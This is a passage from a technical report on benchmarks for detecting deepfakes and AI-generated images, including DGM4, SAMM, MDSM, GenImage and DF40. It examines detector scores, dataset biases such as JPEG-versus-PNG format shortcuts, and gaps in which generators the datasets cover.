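| Original | Altered | 29,441 | 12.8% |
| Altered | Altered | 32,693 | 14.2% |

A program that always answers "fake" is right 66.3% of the time, so an accuracy of 70% on DGM4 is a poor result.

The 29,441 fakes with an unaltered photograph also limit what a face detector can do. A detector that recognised every altered face without error but ignored the captions would catch 80.7% of the fakes and clear every original, for an accuracy of 87.2%. Its AUC would be about 0.90, because it would rank the fakes it caught above every original and the rest no better than chance.

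### HAMMER, and what the caption adds

HAMMER uses one network for the photograph and another for the caption. They are trained with contrastive learning, as in COMICS, to produce similar representations when a pair is genuine and different ones when either the photograph or the caption is altered. To find an altered face, HAMMER compares patches of the photograph with the caption. A third network then combines each word of the caption with the image, and classifiers use its output to classify the pair as genuine or altered, identify the type of alteration and mark the altered words.

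On the full test set, HAMMER had an AUC of 0.932 and an accuracy of 86.4%. CLIP, which the team adapted to the task, had an AUC of 0.832, and ViLT, another general image-and-text model, had 0.852. For 83.8% of the test pairs, HAMMER's box overlapped the correct one by at least half. HAMMER found 68.0% of the altered words, and 75.0% of the words it marked were altered. Rewritten captions were the hardest alteration to recognise.

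If the test set has the same mix as the whole dataset, HAMMER's accuracy was slightly below that of the imaginary detector that sees only faces. Its AUC was higher, so it did get something from the captions. To find out how much, the team removed one half of HAMMER at a time. They seem to have run these tests on separate subsets, one for altered images and one for altered captions:

| Version | AUC on altered images | AUC on altered captions |
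|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 0.940 | – |
| Caption only | – | 0.757 |
| Both | 0.944 | 0.934 |

The caption barely helps HAMMER detect altered images. On these, the model works much like an ordinary deepfake detector, although two such detectors that the team retrained on the same subset scored somewhat lower, at 0.918 and 0.913. A detector can notice that a swapped face contradicts the name in the caption only if it knows what the named person looks like, and traces of editing in the face are easier to learn.

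The photograph matters a great deal for detecting altered captions. A swapped caption is a genuine sentence written about a different picture, so its wording alone should reveal very little. Swaps make up 70% of altered captions, so a detector that recognised every rewritten caption and guessed about the swaps would have an AUC of only 0.65. Surprisingly, HAMMER's caption-only version scored 0.757, and BERT, an ordinary language model, scored 0.808.

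If the subset does have that mix, both must have detected some difference between swapped captions and original ones. One possible difference is how often they name well-known people. The program can only swap in a caption that names somebody who appears in at least one other caption, while many original captions may name no famous person, or nobody at all. A well-known name could then be a sign that the caption is fake. Shao and colleagues report no test of this idea, which would need a set of original captions that name people as often as the swapped ones do.

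HAMMER also failed when the image was badly damaged or the altered face was small. Press photographs often show people at a distance, and detectors shrink the whole picture before examining it. In a picture reduced to 256 pixels across, a face that fills a tenth of the width is about 26 pixels wide.

Another kind of failure involved pairs in which both the photograph and the caption were altered. In one example, the rewritten caption contradicted the person's original expression, which should have exposed the fake. But the program had also changed the expression to one that partly agreed with the new caption, making the fake harder to detect.

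Detectors trained on DGM4 did poorly on the face forgeries in FaceForensics++. HAMMER had an AUC of 0.645, and the two retrained deepfake detectors had AUCs of 0.602 and 0.617. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that HAMMER generalises better. It does, but its AUC is still much closer to chance (0.5) than to the 0.932 it scored on DGM4.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Later detectors have improved on HAMMER slowly:

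| Detector | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HAMMER | 0.932 | 86.4% |
| HAMMER++ | 0.933 | 86.7% |
| UFAFormer | 0.938 | 86.8% |
| M4-BLIP | 0.941 | 86.9% |
| ASAP | 0.944 | 87.7% |
| EMSF | 0.951 | 88.8% |
| MaLSF | 0.956 | 89.4% |

*M4-BLIP* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) combines a general image-and-text model with a deepfake detector that is given only the cropped face. The AUC was 0.900 with the whole photograph and the caption, 0.817 with the face crop and the caption, and 0.941 with all three. A face crop leaves out the setting, such as a podium, football pitch or courtroom, which a model probably needs to detect that a caption belongs to another picture.

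MaLSF, from Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), *Bridging Pixels and Words*, has the best of these scores. It divides the photograph into labelled regions and compares each with the caption, then compares the caption's claims with the regions. The reasoning is that one changed word barely affects a network's overall description of a sentence. In the paper's example, the photograph shows an athlete celebrating with champagne, but according to the caption he "failed" to take part in a sprint finish. Matching "failed" directly against the champagne makes the conflict easier to find.

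Chen and colleagues also describe DGM4 as "the only dataset currently available for this task", which was already out of date. SAMM, published in 2025, has labels for all four tasks, and its creators had tested HAMMER on it. MDSM, also from 2025, has labels for every task except marking altered words. Both datasets were created in response to a complaint about DGM4.

### Are the mismatches too artificial?

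Two 2025 papers criticize DGM4 for altering the image and caption independently, so that they contradict each other. *Beyond Artificial Misalignment* (Shen, Wang et al., 2025) points out that someone who puts Trump's face on Biden's body would normally change the name in the caption too. *The Coherence Trap* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) adds that a modern language model can write a fluent caption to fit the altered picture, whereas DGM4's captions are either recycled or changed by a few words.

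Shen and colleagues' criticism describes DGM4 fairly, except that they write that the inserted faces belong to people who aren't celebrities. The faces come from CelebA-HQ, which consists of celebrities, but DGM4 picks them at random and never puts their names in the captions.

SAMM and MDSM both start with the image and then fit the caption to it:

| | DGM4 | SAMM | MDSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 230,000 | 260,970 | 441,423 |
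| Real photographs | VisualNews | VisualNews, GoodNews | VisualNews, GoodNews, N24News |
| Face swapping | SimSwap, InfoSwap | SimSwap, InfoSwap | SimSwap, e4s |
| Face editing | HFGI, StyleCLIP | HFGI, StyleCLIP | HFGI, StyleCLIP |
| Altered captions | Retrieval, B-GST | Qwen2.5, guided by Qwen2-VL | Qwen2-VL |

For a face swap in SAMM, the language model Qwen2.5 lists the people named in the caption, and Qwen2-VL, which also takes images, picks the name that belongs to the face. The program then swaps in a celebrity's face and replaces the old name with the celebrity's. For a change of expression, Qwen2.5 adds a phrase with the new emotion to the caption. The team checked 500 results from each step by hand and found more than 95% acceptable.

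MDSM uses a similar method but covers more kinds of manipulation. Some of its swapped faces come with the original caption, with the name changed to match the new face, while others come with an entirely new caption from Qwen2-VL. It also has real photographs with invented captions. Some of its face edits change a person's age.

HAMMER did better on SAMM than on DGM4, with an AUC of 0.979 against 0.932 and an accuracy of 92.4% against 86.4%. The opposite would be expected, on both of the newer datasets, if DGM4's contradictions made its fakes easy to detect. Every fake in SAMM has both an altered face and an altered caption, so a detector can use either to identify it. In 29,441 of DGM4's fakes the photograph is untouched, which leaves only the caption. SAMM's language models may also leave a recognisable style in its captions, one of which describes the Greek politician Yannis Varoufakis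 as "under a cloud due to his current sadness".

In SAMM's fakes, the name matches the face, but the celebrity is chosen at random, so the story often makes no sense for that person. One altered caption puts Hamdan bin Mohammed Al Maktoum, the crown prince of Dubai, in a police truck outside a court in Haiti. Shen and colleagues used this mismatch in their detector, RamDG, which looks up each named person in a table of photographs, occupations and achievements. The table raised RamDG's accuracy from 91.0% to 94.7%, and occupation was the most useful entry. The table would help less if a forger chose a more plausible victim.

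The evidence from MDSM is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained HAMMER on Guardian pairs alone, once from DGM4 and once from MDSM, and tested it on other Guardian pairs from the same dataset. Its accuracy was 78.3% for DGM4 and 78.5% for MDSM, so matching captions did not lower its accuracy. Matching captions did make the finer tasks harder. HAMMER's average precision at naming the alteration fell from 67 to 52, and the average overlap between its boxes and the correct ones fell from 61% to 52%.

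After training on Guardian pairs, Zhang and colleagues' own detector, AMD, averaged 88.2% across MDSM's five outlets and 74.5% across DGM4's four. One possible reason for the gap is that Qwen2-VL wrote MDSM's invented captions while people wrote the genuine ones, so a detector can learn to recognise machine-written text. The team partly checked this by testing AMD on captions from four other models. It still worked, though less well on outlets it had not trained on, which shows that it was not relying on one model's style. The test did not show whether AMD would flag a true caption that an editor had polished with a chatbot.

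Models without special training did badly on MDSM. GPT-4o was right 33.9% of the time and Gemini 2.0 38.8%, which suggests that they labeled most of the fakes as genuine. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

So fakes in the newer datasets pair images and captions more realistically, but the datasets are not consistently harder. Detector scores can't show whether readers would notice DGM4's contradictions more easily.

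### DGM4+ and impossible backgrounds

Singh, Amarsinghe and colleagues (2025), in *DGM4+*, raise a different objection, that all of DGM4's alterations are local, affecting one face or some of the words, while a forger can also put a person somewhere they have never been. Their extension adds 5,000 pairs in which the background is wrong, such as a teacher addressing a class on the surface of Mars or a school principal standing on the rings of Saturn.

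DGM4+ has no real photographs, although the paper describes "authentic figures" in absurd settings. OpenAI's gpt-image-1 generated every picture from a description that combined a job, a news event and one of about 250 strange backdrops. Of the image-caption pairs, 2,000 have a caption that fits the picture, 1,500 have an added emotional phrase such as "appears anxious", and 1,500 have an unrelated caption assembled from lists.

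HAMMER scored 19.1% on DGM4+. Singh and colleagues explain that its training rewarded it only for finding altered faces and words, and that it has no category for a wrong background. That is plausible, but the type of image also changed. HAMMER had trained on real press photographs with one edited face, while the DGM4+ pictures were generated whole by gpt-image-1, a newer kind of program. HAMMER may have missed the absurd backgrounds, the traces of gpt-image-1, or both. Adding generated pictures with ordinary backgrounds would help to separate the two.

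The lack of real photographs also makes the other scores hard to interpret. Because every pair is fake, a program that always answers "fake" scores 100%. Singh and colleagues used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, to check whether the caption matched the background better than it matched the people, and this rule flagged 74.3% of the pairs. Researchers cannot use DGM4+ to measure how many genuine news photographs the same rule would flag.

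Prasad and Chakravarthi (2026), in *MiD-VLM*, reported 96.1% accuracy on DGM4+ and compared it with HAMMER's 19.1%. The two numbers almost certainly measure different things. Their training set has 1,400 "authentic" pairs and 1,050 pairs with each of two kinds of altered caption, exactly 70% of Singh and colleagues' 2,000, 1,500 and 1,500. The "authentic" pairs therefore appear to be the generated pictures with fitting captions, which Singh and colleagues had labelled as fakes. If so, a generated picture of a teacher on Mars counts as genuine when its caption mentions Mars, and the test measures whether the caption fits the picture. Even so, MiD-VLM marked no words in 207 of the 446 altered captions it was tested on. Another row of their comparison lists HAMMER's AUC on DGM4 as its accuracy and its accuracy as its F1.

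### What English-language news photography leaves out

The real pictures in DGM4 come from two British and two American outlets. SAMM and MDSM use the same four outlets plus The New York Times, and both reuse VisualNews. If a detector were trained on DGM4 and tested on SAMM, the training and test pictures would therefore come from the same outlets, and might include some of the same photographs.

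Professional photographers probably took most of these pictures, and editors chose them for publication. The collection has few, if any, phone snapshots, screenshots, profile pictures or memes, the forms in which many doctored images circulate. DGM4's filters also exclude large crowds and pictures with no face to alter, such as a faked photograph of a bombed building or a flooded street. The captions are short, edited English sentences, so the dataset lacks long posts, slang, hashtags and other languages.

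Even a move from one English-language outlet to another is enough to cause trouble. Zhang and colleagues trained detectors only on the Guardian pairs of DGM4 and tested them on all four outlets:

| Tested on | HAMMER | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | 78.3% | 84.6% |
| USA Today | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| The Washington Post | 63.5% | 70.3% |
| BBC | 55.0% | 72.4% |

If each outlet has the same share of fakes as DGM4 as a whole, always answering "fake" would beat HAMMER on every outlet except The Guardian. The four image programs and two captioning methods are the same for every outlet, but the outlets differ in their photographs, subjects and caption style. The test does not show which of these differences matters most. The usual random split hides the problem because all four outlets appear in both training and testing.

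Chen and colleagues also tested MaLSF on two collections of Chinese posts from the social network Weibo, where it reached accuracies of 93.5% and 95.5%. But they trained it afresh on each collection, so these results don't show how a detector trained on DGM4's news pictures would perform on social media posts.

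## GenImage: whole generated images compared with ImageNet photographs

This report includes GenImage, which is not a face dataset, because researchers have used it to measure, more directly than on any face dataset, how the choice of real images affects a detector. They changed only the compression of real photographs and counted how many of the detector's verdicts changed. Yan and colleagues suspected that sharpness had a similar effect in DF40 but did not test it this way.

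### One photo collection and eight generators

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) built *GenImage* to be as large as ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used since 2009 to train image-recognition networks. They used 1,331,167 ImageNet photographs as the real class and generated 1,350 fakes for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, or 1.35 million in total. Each subset combines one generator's fakes with a similar number of photographs, and no photograph appears in two subsets. The dataset's licence allows only non-commercial use.

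Five of the generators received the prompt "photo of" followed by the category name. Wukong, a Chinese model, received the same prompt in translation. ADM and BigGAN had been trained on ImageNet and needed only the category label. Using the ImageNet categories keeps the subjects of the real and fake pictures roughly the same, although people who use image generators often write much longer prompts.

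The last column gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image-classification network, after training on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 subset alone:

| Generator | Type | Output size (pixels) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney 5 | Diffusion | 1024 × 1024 | 54.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Diffusion | 512 × 512 | 99.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion | 512 × 512 | 99.7% |
| Wukong | Diffusion | 512 × 512 | 98.2% |
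| GLIDE | Diffusion | 256 × 256 | 61.9% |
| VQDM | Diffusion | 256 × 256 | 56.6% |
| ADM | Diffusion | 256 × 256 | 53.5% |
| BigGAN | GAN | 128 × 128 | 52.0% |

The average of the eight is 72.1%, and papers usually report this kind of average as a GenImage score. Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to similarity between models, since Wukong and the two versions of Stable Diffusion are built alike. These three are also the only generators that output 512-pixel images, so the table can't separate the effect of model similarity from that of image size.

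### Compressing real photographs

ImageNet's photographs are JPEG files, most of them lightly compressed at quality 96, while the fakes in GenImage are lossless PNG files. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) investigated whether detectors use this difference.

They retrained the ResNet-50 detectors with Zhu and colleagues' code and got similar scores. When they compressed the test images at JPEG quality 95, a change few people would notice, accuracy averaged 53.9% over all combinations of training and test subsets. Zhu and colleagues had reported 66.9% without the extra compression. Nearly all the errors were fakes labelled real.

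That result has two possible explanations, because compression can also erase the traces that a generator leaves. So Grommelt and colleagues ran a second test on real photographs, which have no such traces to erase. They took uncompressed portraits from FFHQ, compressed them step by step, and gave them to the detector trained on the Midjourney subset:

| Format of the portraits | Accepted as real |
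|---|---|
| PNG | 80.45% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.84% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.93% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 99.99% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

The detector rejected about one in five of the original portraits but only one in twenty after the lightest compression. The people, cameras and lighting were the same throughout, so the compression must have changed the results.

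The same table also shows that the detector did not rely on compression alone. If it had followed the rule "no compression means fake", it would have rejected every PNG portrait, but it accepted four-fifths of them. The cross-generator scores also suggest this, because all the fakes in GenImage are PNG files and a detector that used only the format would have scored close to 100% on every subset. For these networks, compression seems to have been strong evidence of a real photograph, while its absence was only weak evidence of a fake.

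GenImage's photographs are JPEG files and its generated images are PNG files, which changes how to read some of the original results. Zhu and colleagues found that ResNet-50's accuracy dropped to 51.9% on images compressed at quality 65, and took this as a lack of robustness. CNNSpot, a detector trained on randomly compressed images, scored 97.3% on the same test. Zhu and colleagues also reported 99.9% accuracy on faces, using photographs from the face collection LFW and faces generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. LFW's photographs are JPEG files, so if the generated faces were PNG files like the other generated images in GenImage, the difference in format could have helped there too.

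### A separate test for image size

Each generator in GenImage produces pictures of one fixed size, while ImageNet photographs vary, with many around 450 pixels on a side. Resizing them all to 224 by 224 pixels for ResNet-50 shrinks a typical photograph to about half its width and a Midjourney picture to less than a quarter, hardly changes a GLIDE picture and enlarges a BigGAN one. As with face crops, resizing leaves traces of the original size, which a network could learn. Cropping every picture to one size does not solve the problem, because objects then appear at different scales.

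To test this, Grommelt and colleagues grouped ImageNet photographs by height and width and measured how often detectors classified the photographs in each group as real. They used detectors trained on data without the compression difference, because the original detectors recognised almost every photograph by its JPEG traces, regardless of size.

The detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the fakes they had trained on. The BigGAN detector classified most photographs as real, except very small ones with a side of 100 to 150 pixels. The ADM detector made more mistakes at around 256 pixels and slightly above, and the Midjourney detector did worse on large photographs. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend, as one would expect if most real photographs are about as large as its fakes. Some size groups contained very few photographs, so the overall trend is more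 reliable than the result for any single group.

### Removing both differences

Grommelt and colleagues first removed the compression difference by training only on photographs with JPEG quality 96 and compressing an equal number of fakes to the same quality. Average accuracy on compressed test images rose from 53.9% to 67.2% at quality 95 and from 50.6% to 59.4% at quality 80. The BigGAN detector, which had previously labelled every picture real at quality 95, kept nearly all its accuracy down to quality 60.

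They argue that the usual remedy, compressing training images at random, only reduces the problem, because the photographs are then compressed twice and the fakes once, and a network can learn to detect the second compression.

Removing the size difference required discarding most of the data. They kept photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side, so they could only use the three generators with 512-pixel output. They balanced the number of real and fake pictures in every ImageNet category, cropped everything to 450 pixels and then resized it to 224. The training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. They tested on all eight generators, after compressing the PNG files to quality 96. The table gives average accuracy for ResNet-50 and for Swin-T, a newer type of image network:

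| Trained on | ResNet-50, original | ResNet-50, corrected | Swin-T, original | Swin-T, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 72.2% | 83.9% | 74.1% | 85.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 71.3% | 83.4% | 74.9% | 86.8% |
| Wukong | 71.6% | 80.9% | 73.2% | 84.8% |

The average gain was 11.1 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 11.7 for Swin-T, with less than a quarter of the training data. The largest gain for a single pair of generators was 41 points.

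Correcting compression alone improved the scores on other generators only slightly, so most of the gain came with the size step. That step also changed the cropping and used photographs from all eight subsets, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these changes. The test photographs kept their original range of sizes.

Not every score rose. Accuracy for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion and tested on Wukong fell by about 7 points from the original 98%, which suggests that the equal size of the two generators' images had helped a little in the original test. But accuracy was still about 91%, so Zhu and colleagues were largely right that these models leave similar traces.

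Grommelt and colleagues point out that other differences remain. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a huge collection of web images, while the real class comes from ImageNet, so a detector could learn to distinguish the styles of the two collections. Some generators also add invisible watermarks. Grommelt and colleagues propose training each detector on the same photographs its generator was trained on, which is impossible when a company keeps its training data secret.

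### How one flaw can raise and lower scores

A format shortcut such as "PNG means fake" raises a detector's scores only on test sets where real and fake images differ in format in the same way. The detector may also learn less about the generators because format is an easier cue.

Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, show how large the effect can be. They tested ten existing detectors, including DIRE, which compares an image with a diffusion model's reconstruction of it. They grouped the results by the source of the real photographs:

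| Real photographs | Format | DIRE's average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | JPEG | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | JPEG | 0.997 |
| LAION | JPEG | 0.999 |
| LSUN | JPEG | 0.534 |
| RAISE | Uncompressed | 0.455 |
| FFHQ | Uncompressed | 0.397 |

With GLIDE fakes of the same size, DIRE scored 0.999 against COCO photographs and 0.429 against RAISE photographs. The 2024 paper *RIGID* likewise attributes DIRE's excellent published results to real images being saved as JPEG and fakes as PNG. But DIRE did little better than chance against LSUN photographs, which are also JPEGs, so format is probably not the only thing it had learned.

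Every GenImage subset has JPEG photographs and PNG fakes, so Grommelt and colleagues expected this format difference to help a detector on unfamiliar generators. But removing it also raised scores inside GenImage, and they offer two possible reasons. Without the shortcut, a network has to learn more robust traces of generation, which may be more common across generators. Alternatively, diffusion models trained on JPEG images may imitate compression traces. A detector may then have learned to tell real compression traces from one model's imitation, a skill that would transfer badly to another model. They did not test either explanation.

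### Where else the flaw appears

Grommelt and colleagues found JPEG photographs and PNG fakes in five other collections: the CNNSpot and DIRE datasets, the UniversalFakeDetect benchmark, and two collections by the teams of David Epstein and Jonas Ricker. CNNSpot's photographs are mostly JPEGs that its developers resized and saved as PNG, so traces of the JPEG compression may survive.

Face datasets can have the same problem. The 2026 paper *Fusion Under Component Failure* describes a test set of real FFHQ portraits and fake StyleGAN faces. In a sample of 250 images from each class, every real image used one JPEG quantisation table (the settings that determine how much detail compression discards) and every fake used another. A program could therefore separate the two classes using only the file headers. One detector had an AUC of 0.996 on this set, and the paper concludes that it is impossible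 to tell how much of that score came from traces of generation.

### Corrected versions and who uses them

Grommelt and colleagues released their corrected data and code. *Time Step Generating* (2024) built its own "unbiased" versions of the GLIDE, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Midjourney subsets by selecting images by JPEG quality. Each version has about 113,000 real and 113,000 fake training images. Selecting photographs by quality balances the classes only if the fakes are compressed the same way.

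Many researchers now correct the test images instead. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compresses all the generated images at quality 96 and calls this an established protocol. This matches the compression quality of most ImageNet photographs but not of those saved at lower quality, and it does not correct for differences in image size.

*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested detectors that do not train on fakes, using 800 photographs and 700 fakes from seven of the generators. Re-encoding both classes at quality 95 changed the overall AUCs by 0.01 or less. This is unsurprising, because a detector that never trained on GenImage could not have learned its shortcut.

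The correction mattered more for robustness tests. Before the correction, one detector's AUC rose from 0.740 to 0.762 under heavy compression, as if compression made fakes easier to detect. After it, the rise was half as large and came almost entirely from BigGAN. Zhou and Wang recommend that benchmarks include corrected versions by default, although their own correction still compresses the photographs twice and the fakes once.

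Other teams change the training data more thoroughly. The detector B-Free trains on real photographs paired with generated reconstructions of them, so both classes have the same content (*How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection*, 2025). DDA also matches the pairs in their fine detail.

Only some papers use the corrected versions so far. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the standard GenImage protocol of training on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 subset and testing on all eight subsets.

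### Scores in late 2026

Guo and colleagues call GenImage "nearly saturated". They compared twelve detectors on it and on sets of images from social media and art sites. These are the accuracies for six of them, including their own, PE-SMP:

| Detector | GenImage | Chameleon | SocialRF | WildRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGC | 99.6% | 53.4% | 60.6% | 62.5% |
| PE-SMP | 98.6% | 96.1% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
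| IAPL | 96.8% | 76.6% | 50.6% | 55.1% |
| C2P-CLIP | 96.0% | 51.3% | 46.5% | 48.9% |
| OmniAID | 94.0% | 79.2% | 57.3% | 59.9% |
| DRCT | 82.1% | 59.8% | 67.8% | 74.0% |

PGC had the best score on GenImage but did little better than guessing on Chameleon. DRCT had the worst GenImage score of the twelve detectors but came second on both SocialRF and WildRF. The online images also differ from GenImage in subject, generator and processing, so these results do not separate the effect of the format flaw from these other differences.

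PE-SMP's results show that training on a single GenImage subset can be enough for good scores on online images. These scores are partly due to the large pre-trained image network that PE-SMP is built on, since a simple classifier on the same features averaged 88.1% over seven benchmarks, against 97.2% for PE-SMP. The Chameleon score may also be somewhat inflated, because Guo and colleagues report that their chosen settings were the best of those they tried on Chameleon itself. Other settings scored as low as 73.9%.

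Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test the format flaw more directly in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*. They took 150 real and 150 generated images from each of 24 test sets and made four versions of every image: unprocessed, JPEG, WebP (another compressed format) and a simulation of three reposts on social media. They paired each version of the real images with each version of the fakes, giving 16 combinations. If format doesn't matter to a detector, swapping the versions between the two classes should leave its AUC unchanged. The "format gap" is the average change in AUC after such a swap.

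| Detector | AUC on GenImage | Format gap | AUC in the worst pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAPL | 0.995 | 0.264 | 0.457 |
| SimplicityPrevails | 0.995 | 0.030 | 0.886 |
| OmniAID | 0.991 | 0.127 | 0.703 |
| NPR | 0.986 | 0.357 | 0.132 |
| DDA | 0.980 | 0.069 | 0.757 |
| CuRe | 0.970 | 0.006 | 0.911 |
| B-Free | 0.969 | 0.076 | 0.709 |

Eight of the ten trained detectors had a gap of 0.057 or more. GAPL and SimplicityPrevails have the same AUC on GenImage, but GAPL's gap is almost nine times as large.

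The direction of the error also varies. *BIAS-ID* (2026), a study of how image processing shifts detectors' scores, found that JPEG compression makes AIDE and SPAI more likely to call an image real, while stronger WebP compression raises DRCT's "fake" score. B-Free's scores stayed stable under light and moderate JPEG compression, but it still had a gap in Xu and colleagues' test, which includes WebP and reposting. Training on matched pairs therefore reduces the reliance on format without eliminating it. Xu and colleagues add that reconstructing photographs with a generator leaves its own traces, which a detector can learn instead of format differences.

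## Which generators the datasets cover and which they miss

Detectors do worse on new data partly because file formats and image sizes differ, but also because the fakes may come from generators unlike any in the training set. The table below compares the generators in each dataset. It also includes *ForgeryNet*, which He, Gan and colleagues (2021) built because no earlier dataset used more than eight forgery methods. FS, FR, EFS and FE stand for face swapping, face reenactment, entire face synthesis and face editing. The last two columns give the number of calendar years from the newest generator to the dataset's publication and to 2026.

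| Dataset | Kinds of fake | Methods | Newest generator | Lag at publication | Lag in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ (2019) | FS, FR | 4 | NeuralTextures (2019) | 0 years | 7 years |
| Celeb-DF (2019) | FS | 1 | Its own autoencoder swapper (2019) | 0 years | 7 years |
| ForgeryNet (2021) | FS, FR, EFS, FE | 15 | StarGANv2 (2020) | 1 year | 6 years |
| OpenForensics (2021) | FS, with invented faces | 1 | ALAE (2020) | 1 year | 6 years |
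| DGM4 (2023) | FS, FE, altered captions | 4 for images, 2 for captions | HFGI (2022) | 1 year | 4 years |
| GenImage (2023) | Whole images of any subject | 8 | Midjourney 5 (2023) | 0 years | 3 years |
| DF40 (2024) | FS, FR, EFS, FE | 40 | PixArt-α (2024) | 0 years | 2 years |

The datasets were all current, or nearly so, when they appeared, but researchers have kept training detectors on them as they aged. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors published in 2025 and 2026, all of which were trained on FaceForensics++, whose newest generator dates from 2019.

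A large dataset also looks more up to date than it is when judged by its newest generator. Of the 35 methods for which the DF40 paper gives a year, only two are from 2024, and 16 are from 2021 or earlier.

Which families a dataset covers depends on the classification scheme. ForgeryNet divides its fifteen methods into seven that replace a person's identity and eight that keep it, with no category for wholly synthetic faces. Yan and colleagues sort the same fifteen into six for face swapping, four for reenactment, two for synthesis and three for editing.

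### Kinds of fakes with little or no coverage

Midjourney and HeyGen are the only commercial services in the table's datasets, and HeyGen contributes just 50 videos. Such services cost money and restrict how people use them. Shykula and colleagues reached four commercial video generators through a paid platform. Its restrictions kept them from making fake official statements, and its terms forbid training a detector on the generated videos.

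Recent image models are missing too, because GenImage covers generators only up to 2023 and DF40 only up to early 2024. Autoregressive models, which predict each piece of an image from the pieces before it, are nearly absent. VQGAN, from 2021, works partly this way, but DF40 lists it as a GAN.

No dataset in the table has fully generated video scenes, made either from a written description (text-to-video) or from a single starting image (image-to-video). Computing time is one obstacle. Wan 2.2, an open model from Alibaba, needed about 33 minutes on a high-end graphics processor for each clip in DF26. At that speed, making about 1,500 clips, the number DF40 has for most of its swapping and reenactment methods, would take about 825 hours per method.

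Fakes made with several tools in turn are also rare in the datasets, although a forger can easily edit a face after swapping it. ForgeryNet includes two such chains. One edits the source person's face with StarGANv2 and then transfers it to the target with BlendFace. The other swaps the face with the DeepFakes method and then edits the result with StarGANv2. Running a fake through a second program does not always make it harder to detect, as DF40's test with GFPGAN showed.

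ForgeryNet also has videos in which only some of the frames are fake, and it distorts its forgeries in 36 ways, such as compression and blur. It is unusually large, with 2.9 million images and 221,247 videos. But Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, criticise it for fakes that people can easily recognise, including faces that are off-centre on the head. A dataset can therefore cover many methods and still contain few convincing fakes.

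### Why a count of methods can mislead

Suppose a detector catches 95% of the fakes from 36 methods and 30% of the fakes from four others. Its average over the 40 methods is (36 × 95 + 4 × 30) / 40 = 88.5%. If those four methods produce 80% of the fakes in circulation, the detector catches only 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 95 = 43% of the fakes in circulation. A detector that catches 70% of the fakes from every method would score lower on the benchmark but would catch far more of the fakes in circulation.

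In general, the share of fakes a detector catches is

R = Σ wₘ rₘ,

where rₘ is the share it catches from method m and wₘ is that method's share of the fakes in circulation. A plain average over forty methods sets every wₘ to 1/40. Adding a forty-first method to a dataset supplies another rₘ, but it doesn't tell anyone what the weights are.

Wang and colleagues' DeepfakeGenome extends DF40 to 100 methods. It takes 92 of them from nine existing datasets, including FaceForensics++, DF40 and ForgeryNet, and adds eight image models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Google's Nano Banana and two autoregressive models. The methods are 41 GANs, 35 diffusion models, 13 closed-source models, two autoregressive models and nine older programs of other kinds.

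The averages for the detectors Effort and LSDA over 59 of these methods, 0.675 and 0.729, look fairly close. Grouping the same AUCs by type of generator gives a different picture:

| Type of generator | Methods tested | Effort | LSDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 16 | 0.957 | 0.696 |
| Diffusion | 29 | 0.619 | 0.717 |
| Closed-source | 11 | 0.441 | 0.815 |
| Autoregressive | 2 | 0.542 | 0.822 |
| Computer graphics | 1 | 0.634 | 0.491 |

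Effort is the better choice for someone who mostly receives faces made by old GANs. It does worse than guessing on pictures from commercial services, so LSDA is the better choice when most of the pictures come from those.

Differences between the rows may reflect more than the type of generator, because the methods come from different datasets with different real images. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the content of their collected images differs between methods. They started work in 2025 and have not added the models released since. DeepfakeGenome consists of images, so it does not test detectors on wholly generated video.

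### Face swaps that people posted by early 2020

*Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to measure which deepfakes circulate online. In February 2020, the team collected 1,869 face-swap videos, 1,062 from YouTube and 807 from the Chinese video site Bilibili.

The YouTube creators named their software for 241 videos, and according to them, 94.2% of those videos were made with DeepFaceLab. Pu and colleagues examined six research datasets, including FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF and DFDC, and none used DeepFaceLab. Years later, DF40 included 100 DeepFaceLab videos, a very small share of its clips.

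DeepFaceLab made 94.2% of the videos with a named tool, but its share of deepfakes on YouTube as a whole is probably lower, because hobbyists who use free software may be more likely to credit it. Pu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise DeepFaceLab's output and ran it on the 821 videos with no named tool. It attributed 243 of them to DeepFaceLab. Together with the 227 videos whose creators credited DeepFaceLab, that makes 470 of 1,062, or 44%. The classifier missed 30% of DeepFaceLab faces in testing, so the true share may be higher.

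The Bilibili videos add little to this estimate because they all came from the phone app Zao, and the researchers found them by searching for "zao". The study also left out pornographic deepfakes, so its results don't cover the tools used to make those.

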